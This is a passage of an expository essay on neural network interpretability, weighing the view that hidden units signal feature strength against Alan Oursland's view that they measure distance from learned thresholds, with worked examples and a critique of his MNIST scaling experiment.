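# Do neural networks decide by how strongly units fire or by where inputs lie relative to thresholds?

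## The two readings of a unit's output

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function made of many small, similar parts called units. Each unit takes in a list of numbers and puts out a single number. Training adjusts the units until the network does something useful, such as telling a picture of a 3 from a picture of an 8. Nobody decides in advance what a unit in the middle of the network will respond to, so researchers in interpretability, the field that studies the inner workings of trained networks, have to find out afterwards.

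Researchers usually assume that a unit's output measures strength, so a larger number means the input contains more of some feature. Alan Oursland, an independent researcher, has argued nearly the reverse since 2024, most directly in *Neural Networks Use Distance Metrics* (2024). In his account, small outputs are the meaningful ones because they mark inputs that lie close to something the unit has learned.

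### What a unit computes

A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results, and then adds another number, the bias. The total is the pre-activation, z = w·x + b, where x stands for the inputs, w for the weights and b for the bias. An activation function turns z into the unit's output, its activation. The two activation functions that matter here are ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z), and Abs, which takes the absolute value, so Abs(z) = |z|.

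Take a unit with only two inputs, say the brightness of two pixels, with weights 3 and 4 and a bias of −10.

| Input | Pre-activation z | ReLU output | Abs output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 2) | 12 + 8 − 10 = 10 | 10 | 10 |
| (2, 2) | 6 + 8 − 10 = 4 | 4 | 4 |
| (2, 1) | 6 + 4 − 10 = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 3 + 4 − 10 = −3 | 0 | 3 |
| (0, 0) | 0 + 0 − 10 = −10 | 0 | 10 |

z is zero at the input (2, 1), at (0, 2.5), and at every other point on the line 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 10. This line is the unit's threshold. With more than two inputs, the threshold is a hyperplane, a flat surface that divides the input space in two. A ReLU unit outputs zero on one side of the threshold, and on the other side its output grows with distance from the threshold. An Abs unit's output grows with distance on both sides.

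The straight-line distance from an input to the threshold is |z| divided by the length of the weight vector, which here is 5 (the square root of 3² + 4²). The input (4, 2), with an activation of 10, therefore lies 2 away from the line. This distance is the same under both readings, which differ over whether inputs far from the threshold or inputs close to it show what the unit is for.

Most experiments on this question use MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel grey-scale images of handwritten digits in ten classes, 0 to 9. The networks are tiny by current standards. *Neural Networks Learn Distance Metrics* (Oursland, 2025) uses baseline networks in which each of 128 units receives all 784 pixel values. These units form a hidden layer, so called because their activations feed into another layer and are not the network's output. The last layer computes ten weighted sums of the 128 activations,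 called logits, one for each digit. The network predicts the digit with the largest logit. Accuracy is the share of images it classifies correctly.

### The strength reading

Oursland is only half right to trace the strength reading to the first mathematical model of a neuron. In *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, McCulloch and Pitts (1943) assumed that a neuron either fires or does not, and that it fires when enough of its incoming connections are active at once. They treated each firing as equivalent to the proposition that a stimulus adequate to make that neuron fire has occurred. Their model therefore includes the idea that activity means presence, but it has no notion of degree, since a proposition is true or false and a neuron of this kind cannot fire more or less strongly.

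The perceptron, an early learning machine that Frank Rosenblatt described fifteen years later, works in much the same way. In the main version analysed in *The Perceptron* (Rosenblatt, 1958), a unit adds up excitatory and inhibitory impulses and fires, all or nothing, if the sum reaches its threshold. Rosenblatt mentioned models in which the rate of firing depends on the size of the sum, but set them aside. Strength does matter at a later stage, where two possible responses compete and the one that receives the stronger or more frequent total impulse from its units tends to win. This is an early form of picking the largest logit, but it compares totals over many units and doesn't change what any one unit's output means.

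The physiologist Horace Barlow stated the graded version clearly in 1972, in a set of "speculative dogmas" about single neurons that Information Philosopher's *Horace Barlow* reproduces in part. According to the fifth, a high firing rate corresponds to high certainty that the neuron's trigger feature is present. With "activation" in place of "firing rate", this is the strength reading as most people in machine learning now hold it.

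It became a research method with Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*. They reasoned that the input to which a unit responds most strongly could be a good first approximation to what the unit does, so they set out to construct that input. They began with an image of random pixels and calculated how the unit's response would change if each pixel changed a little. Then they moved every pixel in the direction that raised the response, rescaled the image to the average size of the real ones, and repeated until the response levelled off. They named the procedure activation maximization. (What they maximised was, in the terms used here, the pre-activation.)

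They tried the search on networks trained without labels on handwritten digits, and on others trained on small patches of natural images. To their surprise, most of the nine random starts led to roughly the same picture. The pictures for different units were also mostly distinct, in that the pattern for one unit did not strongly excite the others. This is decent evidence that these units had one dominant peak each, but weaker evidence about what the units mean. The search only looks for inputs that raise a unit's output, so it would return a picture of the peak whether or not the rest of the network relied on it.

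Later work kept this method. *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* added a second network to keep the constructed images looking realistic, and presented the results as revealing the features each neuron had learned. A decade after Erhan and colleagues, the survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019) still defined the task in essentially the same way, as finding the image that maximizes the unit's activation.

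Oursland points out that training also builds in the strength reading. The labels put a 1 on the correct class and a 0 on every other, and cross-entropy, the usual training penalty, shrinks as the correct class's logit rises above the rest. A large logit therefore means "yes" by design. The training setup doesn't specify what a large activation means in a hidden unit, which leaves room for a different reading. The last layer can give a hidden unit's activation a positive weight for one digit and a negative weight for another, so a large activation may count as evidence for the 3 and against the 8, or the reverse.

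### The distance reading

*Interpreting Neural Networks through Mahalanobis Distance* (Oursland, 2024) took the first step by connecting the weighted sums inside a network with the Mahalanobis distance, a statistical measure of how far a point lies from the centre of a cloud of data, adjusted for the cloud's shape. If a unit's output is a distance, a small output means the input is near the point the distance is measured from. Oursland calls this point a prototype, meaning that it stands for a class or a feature.

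Suppose a unit with the weights in the table measures how far an input x departs from the prototype (2, 1) along the direction of those weights. It computes w·(x − prototype), which expands to 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 10. This is the unit in the table, with the prototype's position absorbed into the bias. But a prototype at (0, 2.5) gives the same bias and therefore the same unit. A single unit can measure how far an input is from a surface, but many prototypes could lie on that surface. Oursland accepts something like this. He treats points on the threshold as the prototypes and adds that recovering them becomes computationally intractable as the number of dimensions grows.

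In *Neural Networks Use Distance Metrics* (November 2024), Oursland used experiments on MNIST to argue that classifiers rely much more on features close to the boundary than on those in regions of high activation. This claim about how trained networks behave goes further than the idea about prototypes, since one could call every activation a distance and still find that the network's accuracy depends mainly on large activations.

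Even when a unit clearly outputs large values for one digit, such as 3, Oursland suggests that it may be measuring how far the image is from everything that is not a 3. Its threshold would then lie among the other nine digits, and a large output would mean that the image is unlike all of them. He calls this a disjunctive distance metric and concedes that the distance and strength descriptions lead to the same result. He prefers the distance description because it matches known statistical measures of distance, whereas he has found no comparable statistical measure of strength.

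That reply supports the distance reading less than it seems to. If every large activation can be redescribed as distance from something else, then observing large activations can never count against the distance reading, and a supporter of the strength reading can reinterpret evidence for distance in the same way. Oursland (2025) comes close to saying so himself in *Gradient Descent as Implicit EM in Distance-Based Neural Models*, where he writes that the computation is the same on either reading and only the meaning assigned to it differs. Any testable disagreement must be about which inputs and which activations the network depends on.

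Closeness can also go with large outputs. Neurophysiologists call a neuron "tuned" if it responds most to one preferred stimulus, such as a line at a particular angle, and less and less as the stimulus departs from it (Parker and Newsome, 1998, *Sense and the Single Neuron*). Such a neuron fires most strongly when the stimulus is closest to the preferred one, so the two readings would pick out the same stimuli. A ReLU unit has no such preferred point. Its output keeps growing as the input moves away from the threshold on the active side, which is why activation maximization needs a limit on the size of the image.

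Neither reading has a definition that everyone accepts. Oursland admits that he cannot definitively disprove the strength reading, because some researchers take the maximum activation as the mark of a feature while others look for activations within a certain range. Valle (2025), in *Review of: "Neural Networks Use Distance Metrics"*, replied that the distance metric also needs a clearer definition, and that the paper doesn't make clear how either notion relates to the changes Oursland made to his networks. Valle also noticed that the paper's formula implies 784 hidden units where the code has 128, and doubted that results from a network with one hidden layer would carry over easily to modern deep networks. These complaints are fair, but *Deriving Decoder-Free Sparse Autoencoders from First Principles* (2026) still adopts the distance reading as the first step in designing a sparse autoencoder,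 a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a few active features from a large dictionary.

### Two different boundaries

The claim that classifiers rely on features "near the boundary" is ambiguous, because the boundary could belong to a single unit or to the whole classifier. A unit's threshold is the surface where its pre-activation is zero. The classifier's decision boundary is the set of inputs for which two classes tie for the largest logit. Oursland uses "decision boundary" to mean a unit's threshold, but most readers would take the phrase to mean the classifier's boundary.

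The two readings can differ widely. Suppose a network tells ones from sevens by a single number, the length of the horizontal stroke at the top. It has two ReLU units, one with a threshold of 0 and the other with a threshold of 10. Above its threshold, each unit outputs the length minus the threshold. The logit for "seven" is the sum of the two outputs, and the logit for "one" is always 4.

The two classes tie at kilometre 4, where the first unit outputs 4 and the second is still off. An image there is as ambiguous as possible, but it is 4 kilometres from the nearest unit threshold. An image at kilometre 10.1 has only just crossed the second unit's threshold, but it is more than 6 kilometres past the decision boundary, and the network classifies it as a seven by a wide margin (10.2 against 4).

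So evidence that a network is sensitive near its units' thresholds is not by itself evidence about inputs near the decision boundary, and vice versa. Oursland cites work on adversarial examples, images altered imperceptibly to change the prediction, as fitting his view. These images show that the classifier's decision boundary can pass very close to an ordinary picture, but not where the picture lies relative to any one unit's threshold.

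### Which inputs to look at

The choice of reading determines which inputs someone examines to understand a network. For the unit with weights 3 and 4, activation maximization over inputs of length 5 selects (3, 4), which gives an output of 15. This input points in the same direction as the weights, as Erhan and colleagues noted it must for any unit in the first layer. Someone who holds the distance reading would instead examine inputs at the threshold, such as (2, 1) and (0, 2.5), and ask what they have in common. These look nothing like (3, 4), so they would lead to a different description of the unit.

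With real images, the two readings could differ as much as "this unit detects 3s" and "this unit has learned what the other digits share". The choice of reading also changes the practical work. For an Abs unit, the inputs nearest the threshold are those with the smallest activations. For a ReLU unit, a list of the smallest activations is nearly useless for finding these inputs, because (2, 1), which lies on the threshold, and (0, 0), which lies 2 away, both give zero. One has to record the pre-activations instead.

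## What the mathematics says about strength and distance

An input's distance from a unit's threshold is |z| / ‖w‖, where z is the unit's pre-activation and ‖w‖ is the length of its weight vector w. The shortest route from an input x to the threshold runs parallel to w. A step of −t·w along it changes the pre-activation from z to z − t‖w‖², which is zero when t = z/‖w‖². The step then has length |t|·‖w‖ = |z| / ‖w‖. For example, a unit with weights (3, 4) and a bias of −10 has z = 10 at the input (4, 2). The step to the threshold subtracts 0.4 × (3, 4) = (1.2, 1.6) and lands on (2.8, 0.4), where z = 8.4 + 1.6 − 10 = 0.

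After training, the weight norm ‖w‖ is fixed, so an Abs unit's output is a constant times the input's distance from the threshold. The same is true of a ReLU unit on its active side. "Strongly active" and "far past the threshold" therefore describe the same inputs, and one unit's outputs alone are not enough to tell the two readings apart.

Between units the constant does vary. A unit with weights 0.3 and 0.4 and a bias of −1 has the same threshold as the one above, but it outputs 1 where the other outputs 10. This difference need not matter to the network, because the next layer can multiply its incoming weights by ten. Balestriero and Baraniuk (2022), in *Batch Normalization Explained*, prove a version of this point: a scale factor on a layer's units adds nothing to what the network can compute, since later parameters can absorb it. (Multiplying a ReLU or Abs unit's output by a positive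 constant also leaves its threshold where it was.)

In deeper layers, x is the activations from the layer below, not the image. *On the Geometry of Deep Learning* (Balestriero, Humayun and Baraniuk, 2024) explains that a later unit's threshold is flat in the space of those activations but folds in pixel space wherever it meets an earlier unit's threshold. The distance in pixel space from an image to the folded surface is not a constant multiple of |z|, so strength and distance are strictly the same quantity only in the space of the layer's own inputs. The two distances are still related, because Balestriero and Baraniuk show that moving a unit's threshold closer to the activations an image produces also moves the folded surface closer to the image.

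### From a cloud of data to a unit

The distance described so far is measured to a surface. In October 2024, Oursland linked it to the Mahalanobis distance, interpreting the same number as one part of an input's distance from the centre of a cloud of data.

Let μ be the mean of the cloud and Σ its covariance matrix, a table of how much the data vary in each coordinate and how the coordinates vary together. The Mahalanobis distance of x from the mean is

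D(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)].

The Σ⁻¹ term gives more weight to a displacement in directions where the data vary little and less weight where they vary a lot.

The distance can now be split up by direction. Every cloud has a set of perpendicular directions v₁, v₂ and so on, its principal components, along which the data vary without correlation. If the variances along them are λ₁, λ₂ and so on, then

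D(x)² = [v₁·(x − μ)]²/λ₁ + [v₂·(x − μ)]²/λ₂ + …

Each term is the square of a number of standard deviations. For a single component, that number is

|λ^(−1/2) v·(x − μ)|.

Now set w = λ^(−1/2) v and b = −w·μ. The expression becomes |w·x + b|, which is exactly what an Abs unit computes. (The October 2024 paper prints this last line as |Wx − b| with b already negative, a slip in the sign that Oursland's later work corrects.)

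The unit with weights 3 and 4 fits the scheme, for example, for a cloud with mean (2, 1) and a standard deviation of 0.2 along the direction (0.6, 0.8). Then λ = 0.04 and λ^(−1/2) = 5, so w = (3, 4) and b = −(6 + 4) = −10. If the cloud's standard deviation along the other principal component, (−0.8, 0.6), is 0.5, the same calculation gives a second Abs unit with weights −1.6 and 1.2 and a bias of 2.

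| Input | First unit | Second unit | Mahalanobis distance from (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 1.2 | 4.18 |
| (4, 2) | 10 | 2 | 10.20 |
| (0, 2.5) | 0 | 5 | 5 |

In the last row, the first unit outputs zero for an input that is five standard deviations from the mean. The input is at the prototype only when both units output zero. Oursland supposes that the next layer clusters the outputs, and he doesn't require the network to combine them into a full Mahalanobis distance. An ordinary next layer adds the outputs without squaring them, so with equal weights it would get 5.2 for (2, 2) instead of 4.18.

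The derivation starts from a cloud and arrives at a unit, but a matching cloud can be constructed for any unit. If v is the direction of w, λ is 1/‖w‖², and μ is any point on the threshold, the unit measures a Mahalanobis component of the cloud with those parameters, even if no such cloud exists in the data. Every trained Abs network can therefore be described this way. The testable claim is that the cloud does exist in the data, so that the threshold passes through the mean of a real cluster and the cluster's spread along w is close to 1/‖w‖. Oursland's paper reported no experiments and left testing this claim to later work.

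He also doubted that networks would find the principal components themselves. Dividing each component by its standard deviation (whitening) turns a stretched cloud of data into a round one, which looks the same after any rotation. If z₁ and z₂ are the pre-activations of the two units above, then the squares of (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₁ − z₂)/√2 have the same sum as z₁² and z₂², so units computing these values preserve the total distance equally well. Both new units are zero at (2, 1) as well. Rotation leaves the mean in place, so Oursland still expects the learned thresholds to pass through it.

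This prediction needs careful handling because batch normalization, a common training aid, makes a version of it true without any learning. Batch normalization takes each unit's weighted sum, subtracts the sum's average over the current batch of training examples, and divides by its standard deviation. The unit's pre-activation is therefore zero at the mean of the layer's inputs, and elsewhere it gives the distance from that mean in standard deviations. Balestriero and Baraniuk prove that this position of the threshold minimises its average squared distance to the inputs. This holds even when the weights are random, and it does not depend on the labels.

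The condition w·μ + b = 0 is the same as Oursland's, but here μ is the mean of all the examples, 3s and 8s together, rather than of one class or cluster. (Batch normalization normally includes a learned shift that can move the threshold off the mean, though Balestriero and Baraniuk found that fixing the shift at zero had a negligible effect on performance.) A threshold through the overall mean is therefore weak evidence that a unit has learned a prototype. A threshold through the mean of one class would be better evidence.

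### ReLU units and negation

Most networks use ReLU and not Abs. Two ReLU units can do the work of one Abs unit, because

|z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z).

For z = 4 the terms are 4 and 0, and for z = −3 they are 0 and 3. The second unit must have the same weights and bias as the first but with their signs reversed, and the next layer must give both units the same weight. Ordinary networks don't have to contain such pairs, so finding out whether one does requires inspecting it.

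Oursland also proposed a version with a single ReLU unit. It reverses the sign of the pre-activation and shifts the threshold to just outside the cluster:

y = max(0, −w·x − b + δ),

where δ is the largest deviation that still counts as inside the cluster. At the cluster mean w·x + b is zero, so the output is δ. With δ = 2 the two kinds of unit compare as follows.

| w·x + b | Abs unit | Single shifted ReLU unit |
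|---|---|---|
| −10 | 10 | 12 |
| −2 (edge of cluster) | 2 | 4 |
| 0 (mean) | 0 | 2 |
| 2 (edge of cluster) | 2 | 0 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 |

The unit gives a middling output at the prototype and its smallest output at one edge of the cluster and everywhere beyond that edge. Oursland argues that Abs and ReLU are functionally comparable because later layers can adapt to either range. This is fair inside the cluster, where a later layer can subtract 2 and recover the signed deviation. Outside it, the unit gives the same zero at 2 and at 10. A small activation of this unit therefore does not mean that the input is close to the prototype, and searching its smallest activations would not find the prototype.

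A network can also turn a distance into a strength. One of Oursland's suggestions is ReLU(δ − |z|), which for δ = 2 outputs 2 at the prototype and falls to zero at the cluster's edges. This unit is most active where the Abs unit inside it is least active. Negative weights in later layers have a similar effect. If an Abs unit outputs how far an image departs from a typical 3, a weight of −1 from that unit to the logit for 3 makes the logit higher when the activation is smaller.

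Oursland concedes that negation converts distance metrics and intensity metrics into each other, and that later weights can apply their own negation and so obscure which kind the internal units learned. I think this is the most important point in the paper for anyone designing an experiment. A negative weight from a hidden unit into the logit for 3 is equally consistent with a unit that measures distance from 3s and a unit that detects something 8s have and 3s lack.

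### The output layer compares distances

At the output, strength has a settled meaning: the largest logit wins. Yet the ordinary output layer can also be read as choosing the nearest prototype. Let h be the list of activations that enters the last layer, and let μ be the prototype of some class in the same space. Expanding the square gives

−½‖h − μ‖² = μ·h − ½‖μ‖² − ½‖h‖².

The first two terms on the right are a weighted sum plus a bias, with μ as the weights and −½‖μ‖² as the bias. The third term depends only on the input, so it is the same for every class. Softmax, which turns logits into probabilities, raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the sum of those powers. The third term multiplies every power by the same factor, which cancels in the division.

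If h = (3, 1) and the prototypes are (2, 1) for class A and (0, 2) for class B, the squared distances are 1 and 10, so the scores on the left-hand side are −0.5 and −5. The linear layer gives class A 6 + 1 − 2.5 = 4.5 and class B 2 − 2 = 0. Both pairs differ by 4.5, so both give class A a probability of about 0.99. The explanation that A wins because its logit is larger and the explanation that A wins because its prototype is nearer therefore describe the same calculation.

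Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, used the same expansion to show that their classifier, which compares squared distances to class averages, is equivalent to a linear layer. The argument extends to Mahalanobis distance if every class forms a Gaussian cloud with its own mean μ but the same covariance Σ. For this case, *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) gives the matching softmax classifier's weights as μᵀΣ⁻¹ and its bias as −½μᵀΣ⁻¹μ plus the logarithm of the class's frequency. The classes must share Σ because otherwise the term in the squared input would differ between them and would not cancel.

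The cancelled term carries information about how far the input is from all the prototypes. Without it, a softmax layer compares the input's distances to the prototypes but does not show how large they are. If h moves to (30, 10), for example, the logits become 67.5 and 18, and the classifier is almost certain of class A, although h is more than 29 away from A's prototype. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) scores an input by its Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class instead, because softmax confidence can be high for abnormal inputs that lie far from the decision boundary.

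As with the hidden units, one can always construct prototypes, by setting each class's prototype equal to its weight vector and treating whatever is left of the bias as a preference for some classes over others. These prototypes are not unique, because adding the same vector to every class's weights changes all the logits by the same amount and leaves the probabilities unchanged. To find out whether any of them matches the average activations of real 3s or 8s, one would have to measure class means in trained networks.

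### A layer as a partition

The same algebra applies to a hidden ReLU unit, but the prototype is in a quite different place from Oursland's. A ReLU unit outputs the larger of 0 and w·x + b. Balestriero and Baraniuk (2018), in *From Hard to Soft*, show that when b = −½‖w‖², the unit is on exactly when x is closer to the point w than to the origin. For other biases, they give a statistical version in which the two points are the centres of Gaussian clouds and one cloud may be more common than the other.

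Balestriero, Cosentino and colleagues (2019), in *The Geometry of Deep Networks*, put this in geometric form. A power diagram divides up a space among a set of centres, giving each point to the centre for which the squared distance minus a fixed allowance is smallest. With equal allowances, every point simply goes to the nearest centre. A ReLU unit creates a power diagram with two centres. The origin has no allowance, and w has an allowance of ‖w‖² + 2b. Multiplying out shows that

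2z = ‖x‖² − (‖x − w‖² − ‖w‖² − 2b).

The pre-activation therefore measures how much closer x is to w than to the origin, after subtracting the allowance from the squared distance to w. For the unit with weights (3, 4) and a bias of −10, the allowance is 25 − 20 = 5. At (2, 1), which is on the threshold, the adjusted squared distance to (3, 4) is 10 − 5 = 5, equal to the squared distance to the origin. At (4, 2), the adjusted squared distance to (3, 4) is 0 and the squared distance to the origin is 20. The unit's output is half the difference, 10.

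In this distance account, large activations go with the prototype. The prototype is (3, 4), well inside the active region, and the decision is least certain at the threshold. In Oursland's account of the same numbers, the prototype is on the threshold at (2, 1), and large activations mean that the input is unlike it. The formulas permit both accounts. Even in the first account, the output does not quite measure closeness to (3, 4), because it compares the input's distance from (3, 4) with its distance from the origin. The input (30, 40) is far from (3, 4) but gives an output of 240 because it is even farther from the origin.

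*From Hard to Soft* also interprets |z| in a way that fits either view. Balestriero and Baraniuk point out that a unit's on/off choice contains no information about how confident that choice is, and that this confidence is related to the distance from the boundary. In their Gaussian model, the probability that an input belongs to the "on" cloud is 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which is 0.5 at the threshold, about 0.98 at z = 4, and above 0.9999 at z = 10. Distance from the threshold then measures certainty, much as firing rate did for Barlow, and nearly all of the change in certainty occurs when |z| is small.

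For a whole layer, the regions of the power diagram correspond to on/off patterns. A layer of 128 ReLU units can have as many as 2¹²⁸ regions, and the centre of each is the sum of the weight vectors of the units that are on. Two findings in *The Geometry of Deep Networks* are evidence against treating these centres as prototypes in Oursland's sense. First, Balestriero and colleagues computed the centres for an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, and found that with increasing depth the allowances pushed the centres away from their own regions. A point outside a region is a poor example of the inputs inside it. Second, in networks of ordinary size, they never found more than one image in a region at any point in training. Regions this small can't each stand for a category such as "3", though a category might be spread over thousands of them.

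### Gradient descent as implicit EM

The most ambitious use of the distance reading is Oursland's *Gradient Descent as Implicit EM in Distance-Based Neural Models*, published in December 2025 and revised in July 2026. EM, or expectation-maximization, is a classical method for finding clusters in data. It alternates between two steps. The first divides each data point among the clusters according to how well each cluster fits it, and these shares are called the clusters' responsibilities for that point. The second adjusts each cluster to fit the data better, weighting each point by the cluster's responsibility for it. Oursland argues that ordinary training does something similar, even though it isn't explicitly designed to.

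Suppose a network computes distances d₁, d₂ and so on from an input to several prototypes, and consider the quantity

L = log(e^(−d₁) + e^(−d₂) + …).

Only one term in the bracket depends on d₁, and its derivative is −e^(−d₁). The derivative of a logarithm divides by what is inside it, so

∂L/∂d₁ = −e^(−d₁) / (e^(−d₁) + e^(−d₂) + …) = −r₁,

where r₁ is the responsibility of the first prototype. The same holds for every other prototype, hence the general form ∂L/∂d = −r. With distances of 1 and 3, the powers are about 0.368 and 0.050, which makes the responsibilities 0.88 and 0.12. Lengthening the first distance by a small amount lowers L by 0.88 of that amount.

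For a classifier trained with cross-entropy, Oursland takes each logit as a negative distance. The loss is then the correct class's distance plus L. Its derivative with respect to a class's distance is −r for a wrong class and 1 − r for the correct one. If the two distances above belong to two classes, the second of them correct, the derivatives are −0.88 and +0.88, so a training step lengthens the first distance and shortens the second. This is the textbook gradient for logits, predicted probability minus target, with its sign changed. Oursland acknowledges that the identity is an old one, a special case of Fisher's identity from the statistical literature on EM. He claims only to have noticed that standard training objectives already satisfy it.

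He says himself that the theorem doesn't need the distance reading. The result is purely algebraic and holds for any quantities d, so it isn't evidence that they are distances. Elsewhere in the paper he calls the distance reading the load-bearing step of the framework. I think the two remarks are compatible, because the claim that the derivatives deserve to be called inference depends on that reading, even though the mathematics doesn't.

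Oursland prefers distances because the Mahalanobis distance already contains a probability. The density of a Gaussian falls off as e^(−D²/2), so exponentiating undoes a logarithm already present in the distance, whereas for an arbitrary score it would be one choice among many. However, the exponent must be −D²/2, and an Abs unit outputs D itself. At four standard deviations, e^(−D) is about 0.018, while the Gaussian's value relative to its peak is about 0.0003. The argument therefore works for the squared distances Oursland uses in one of the paper's extensions, but not for Abs outputs plugged directly into L.

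A smaller difficulty is that treating a logit as minus a distance turns a logit of 4.5 into a distance of −4.5, and distances cannot be negative. Restoring the cancelled term fixes this. In the example with h = (3, 1), subtracting ½‖h‖² = 5 from the logits 4.5 and 0 gives −0.5 and −5, which are minus the half-squared distances 0.5 and 5.

The theorem also applies only to distances that enter the loss directly, which in a classifier are the logits. A hidden unit receives its training signal through the weights above it, and those weights can have either sign. For softmax operations inside a network, such as those in a transformer's attention layers, Oursland derives a different rule and restricts the full EM interpretation to the loss. The identity therefore doesn't show whether a hidden unit's small or large outputs mark a feature, and the two readings differ over hidden units.

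The paper also warns about distances that a network can rescale. Without labels, maximising L rewards small distances, and training can make every distance zero by shrinking the weights to zero. A true Gaussian model prevents this with an extra term that penalises collapsing weights, but most neural objectives omit it. The constant ‖w‖ is harmless when one compares inputs for a single trained unit, but without the extra term, training can shrink ‖w‖ to reduce the distances.

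### What remains to be measured

The algebra leaves three questions about trained networks to experiment.

Knowing which side of each threshold an input is on is not enough in general to classify it, since the logits still vary among inputs with the same on/off pattern. In the network that distinguishes ones from sevens by the length of a stroke, lengths of 3 and 5 both turn the first unit on and leave the second off, but 3 is a one and 5 is a seven. With many more thresholds, the pattern becomes far more informative. If no two training images share a pattern, a list of patterns and their labels would classify them all. It is harder to determine whether patterns alone are enough for images the network has never seen.

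It is also unclear which part of a unit's range carries the information that later layers use. The distance formula gives every input a distance but doesn't determine where the data fall. Training can change this a great deal. Balestriero and colleagues trained a four-layer network with 200 units per layer on MNIST digits. When the network first classified nearly all the training images correctly, thresholds were dense around those images. After about 37 times as much further training, the part of input space they examined had half as many regions, and nearly all the thresholds there had moved to the classifier's decision boundary, leaving very few around the training images. An average over the whole training set showed the same trend.

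The network classified nearly all of the training images correctly at both stages, so it didn't need them to lie close to many thresholds. This is some evidence against a distance reading in which typical examples lie on the thresholds, but it is not decisive, because the measurement counts the thresholds near an image and doesn't test which activations the later layers depend on. Testing that requires changing or removing activations in one part of the range and checking whether accuracy falls.

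To tell whether a feature's presence goes with large or small values, one needs evidence of the feature that doesn't come from the unit itself, such as the image's label. The unit with weights 3 and 4 outputs 0 for one candidate prototype, (2, 1), and 15 for the other, (3, 4). One could record its pre-activations for inputs known to contain the feature and see whether they cluster around 0 or well above it. They might do neither if the unit responds to different things in different parts of its range.

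## Changing how strongly the units fire: scaling and clipping

Oursland based his claim that networks use distance metrics on a November 2024 experiment in which he changed a trained network's activations to see whether it started making mistakes. He multiplied or capped the hidden units' values, intending to disturb strength, and shifted them by a constant, intending to disturb distance. Shifting did far more damage. His argument relies on this difference, so it only works if multiplying and capping are valid tests of strength. Multiplying is not, because simple algebra predicts the result whatever the units represent.

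### The experiment

Oursland trained 20 networks with ReLU units and 20 with Abs units. Each network has a single hidden layer of 128 units between the MNIST pixels and the ten logits. Each training run made 5,000 passes (epochs) through the training images and updated the weights once per pass, using all the images together (full-batch training).

Between each hidden unit's pre-activation z and its activation function, he inserted an extra step that computes

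min(scale·z + offset, clip).

During training the scale was 1, the offset 0 and the clip infinite, so the step had no effect. After training he changed these settings, left the weights alone, and measured the accuracy again. He reasoned that accuracy should fall if the change disturbed what the network uses, and should hold steady otherwise. He called his two strength tests heuristics.

Before any change, the ReLU networks classified 98.33% of the training images correctly on average, and the Abs networks 99.99%. Oursland used the training images throughout to see how the changes affected the features learned from them. On test images, the averages were 95.61% for the ReLU networks and 95.29% for the Abs networks. The Abs networks' higher training accuracy did not carry over to new images, so some of what a perturbation destroys in them may be detail that helps only with the training images.

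### Scaling

In the scaling test, Oursland multiplied every hidden unit's pre-activation by the same factor. The table gives the average accuracy over the 20 runs.

| Scale | ReLU accuracy (%) | Abs accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1000% | 98.33 | 99.99 |
| 100% (no change) | 98.33 | 99.99 |
| 50% | 98.33 | 99.99 |
| 25% | 98.31 | 99.98 |
| 10% | 98.10 | 99.98 |
| 5% | 97.33 | 99.86 |
| 1% | 75.33 | 94.76 |

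Making every activation ten times larger left accuracy unchanged to two decimal places. Making them ten times smaller lowered the ReLU networks' accuracy by about a quarter of a percentage point. Accuracy fell badly only when activations were scaled to 1% of their original size.

Oursland took the stable part of the table as a sign that the networks don't rely much on the absolute size of activations. He argued that doubling a strong signal ought to make it stronger, yet the networks behaved as before. He acknowledged that scaling also changes the small activations that matter on the distance reading, but said that the change is small because they are small. This is true in absolute terms, but scaling changes all activations by the same proportion, so scaling to 50% halves an activation of 0.1 as well as an activation of 10.

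### Why scaling hardly changes the predictions

Multiplying z by a positive number s never changes its sign, so

ReLU(sz) = s·ReLU(z) and |sz| = s|z|.

If h is the list of hidden activations, scaling turns it into s·h. The last layer normally computes the logits as W₂h + b₂, where W₂ contains its weights and b₂ its ten biases. After scaling, the logits are

s·W₂h + b₂.

Without the output biases, scaling would multiply every logit by s. The largest logit would stay the largest, so each image would get the same prediction at every scale. The hidden units' biases don't affect this, because the network adds them before the scaling. *Scalar Invariant Networks with Zero Bias* (2022) proves a related result for brightening or dimming the input image, where the prediction is guaranteed to stay the same only if no layer has a bias.

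With output biases, the winner can change. Dividing all the logits by s doesn't alter their order, so the scaled network makes the same predictions as an unscaled one with the logits

W₂h + b₂/s.

Scaling the activations to 1% therefore has the same effect on predictions as multiplying the output biases by 100, and scaling them to 1000% has the same effect as dividing the biases by 10.

Suppose that for an image of a 3, the weighted sums are 6 for "3" and 4 for "8", and the output biases are 0 and 0.1.

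| Scale | Logit for "3" | Logit for "8" | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1000% | 60 | 40.1 | 3 |
| 100% | 6 | 4.1 | 3 |
| 10% | 0.6 | 0.5 | 3 |
| 5% | 0.3 | 0.3 | tie |
| 1% | 0.06 | 0.14 | 8 |

A bias too small to matter at the normal scale decides the outcome when activations are scaled to 1%. As the scale approaches zero, every image ends up in the class with the largest output bias. Images for which that class was already a close second switch first, and clear cases switch last. Oursland's results fit this pattern, since scaling the activations up has no effect and performance drops only once they are very small.

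The explanation requires the networks to have had output biases, and two signs suggest they did. First, without output biases, scaling could not have lowered accuracy, apart from rounding errors, yet it did at 1%. Second, in February 2025, Oursland trained networks of the same size in the same way, with and without output biases. The average test accuracy was 95.69% for ReLU and 95.23% for Abs with biases, and 96.62% and 95.87% without them. The November figures of 95.61% and 95.29% are much closer to those with biases.

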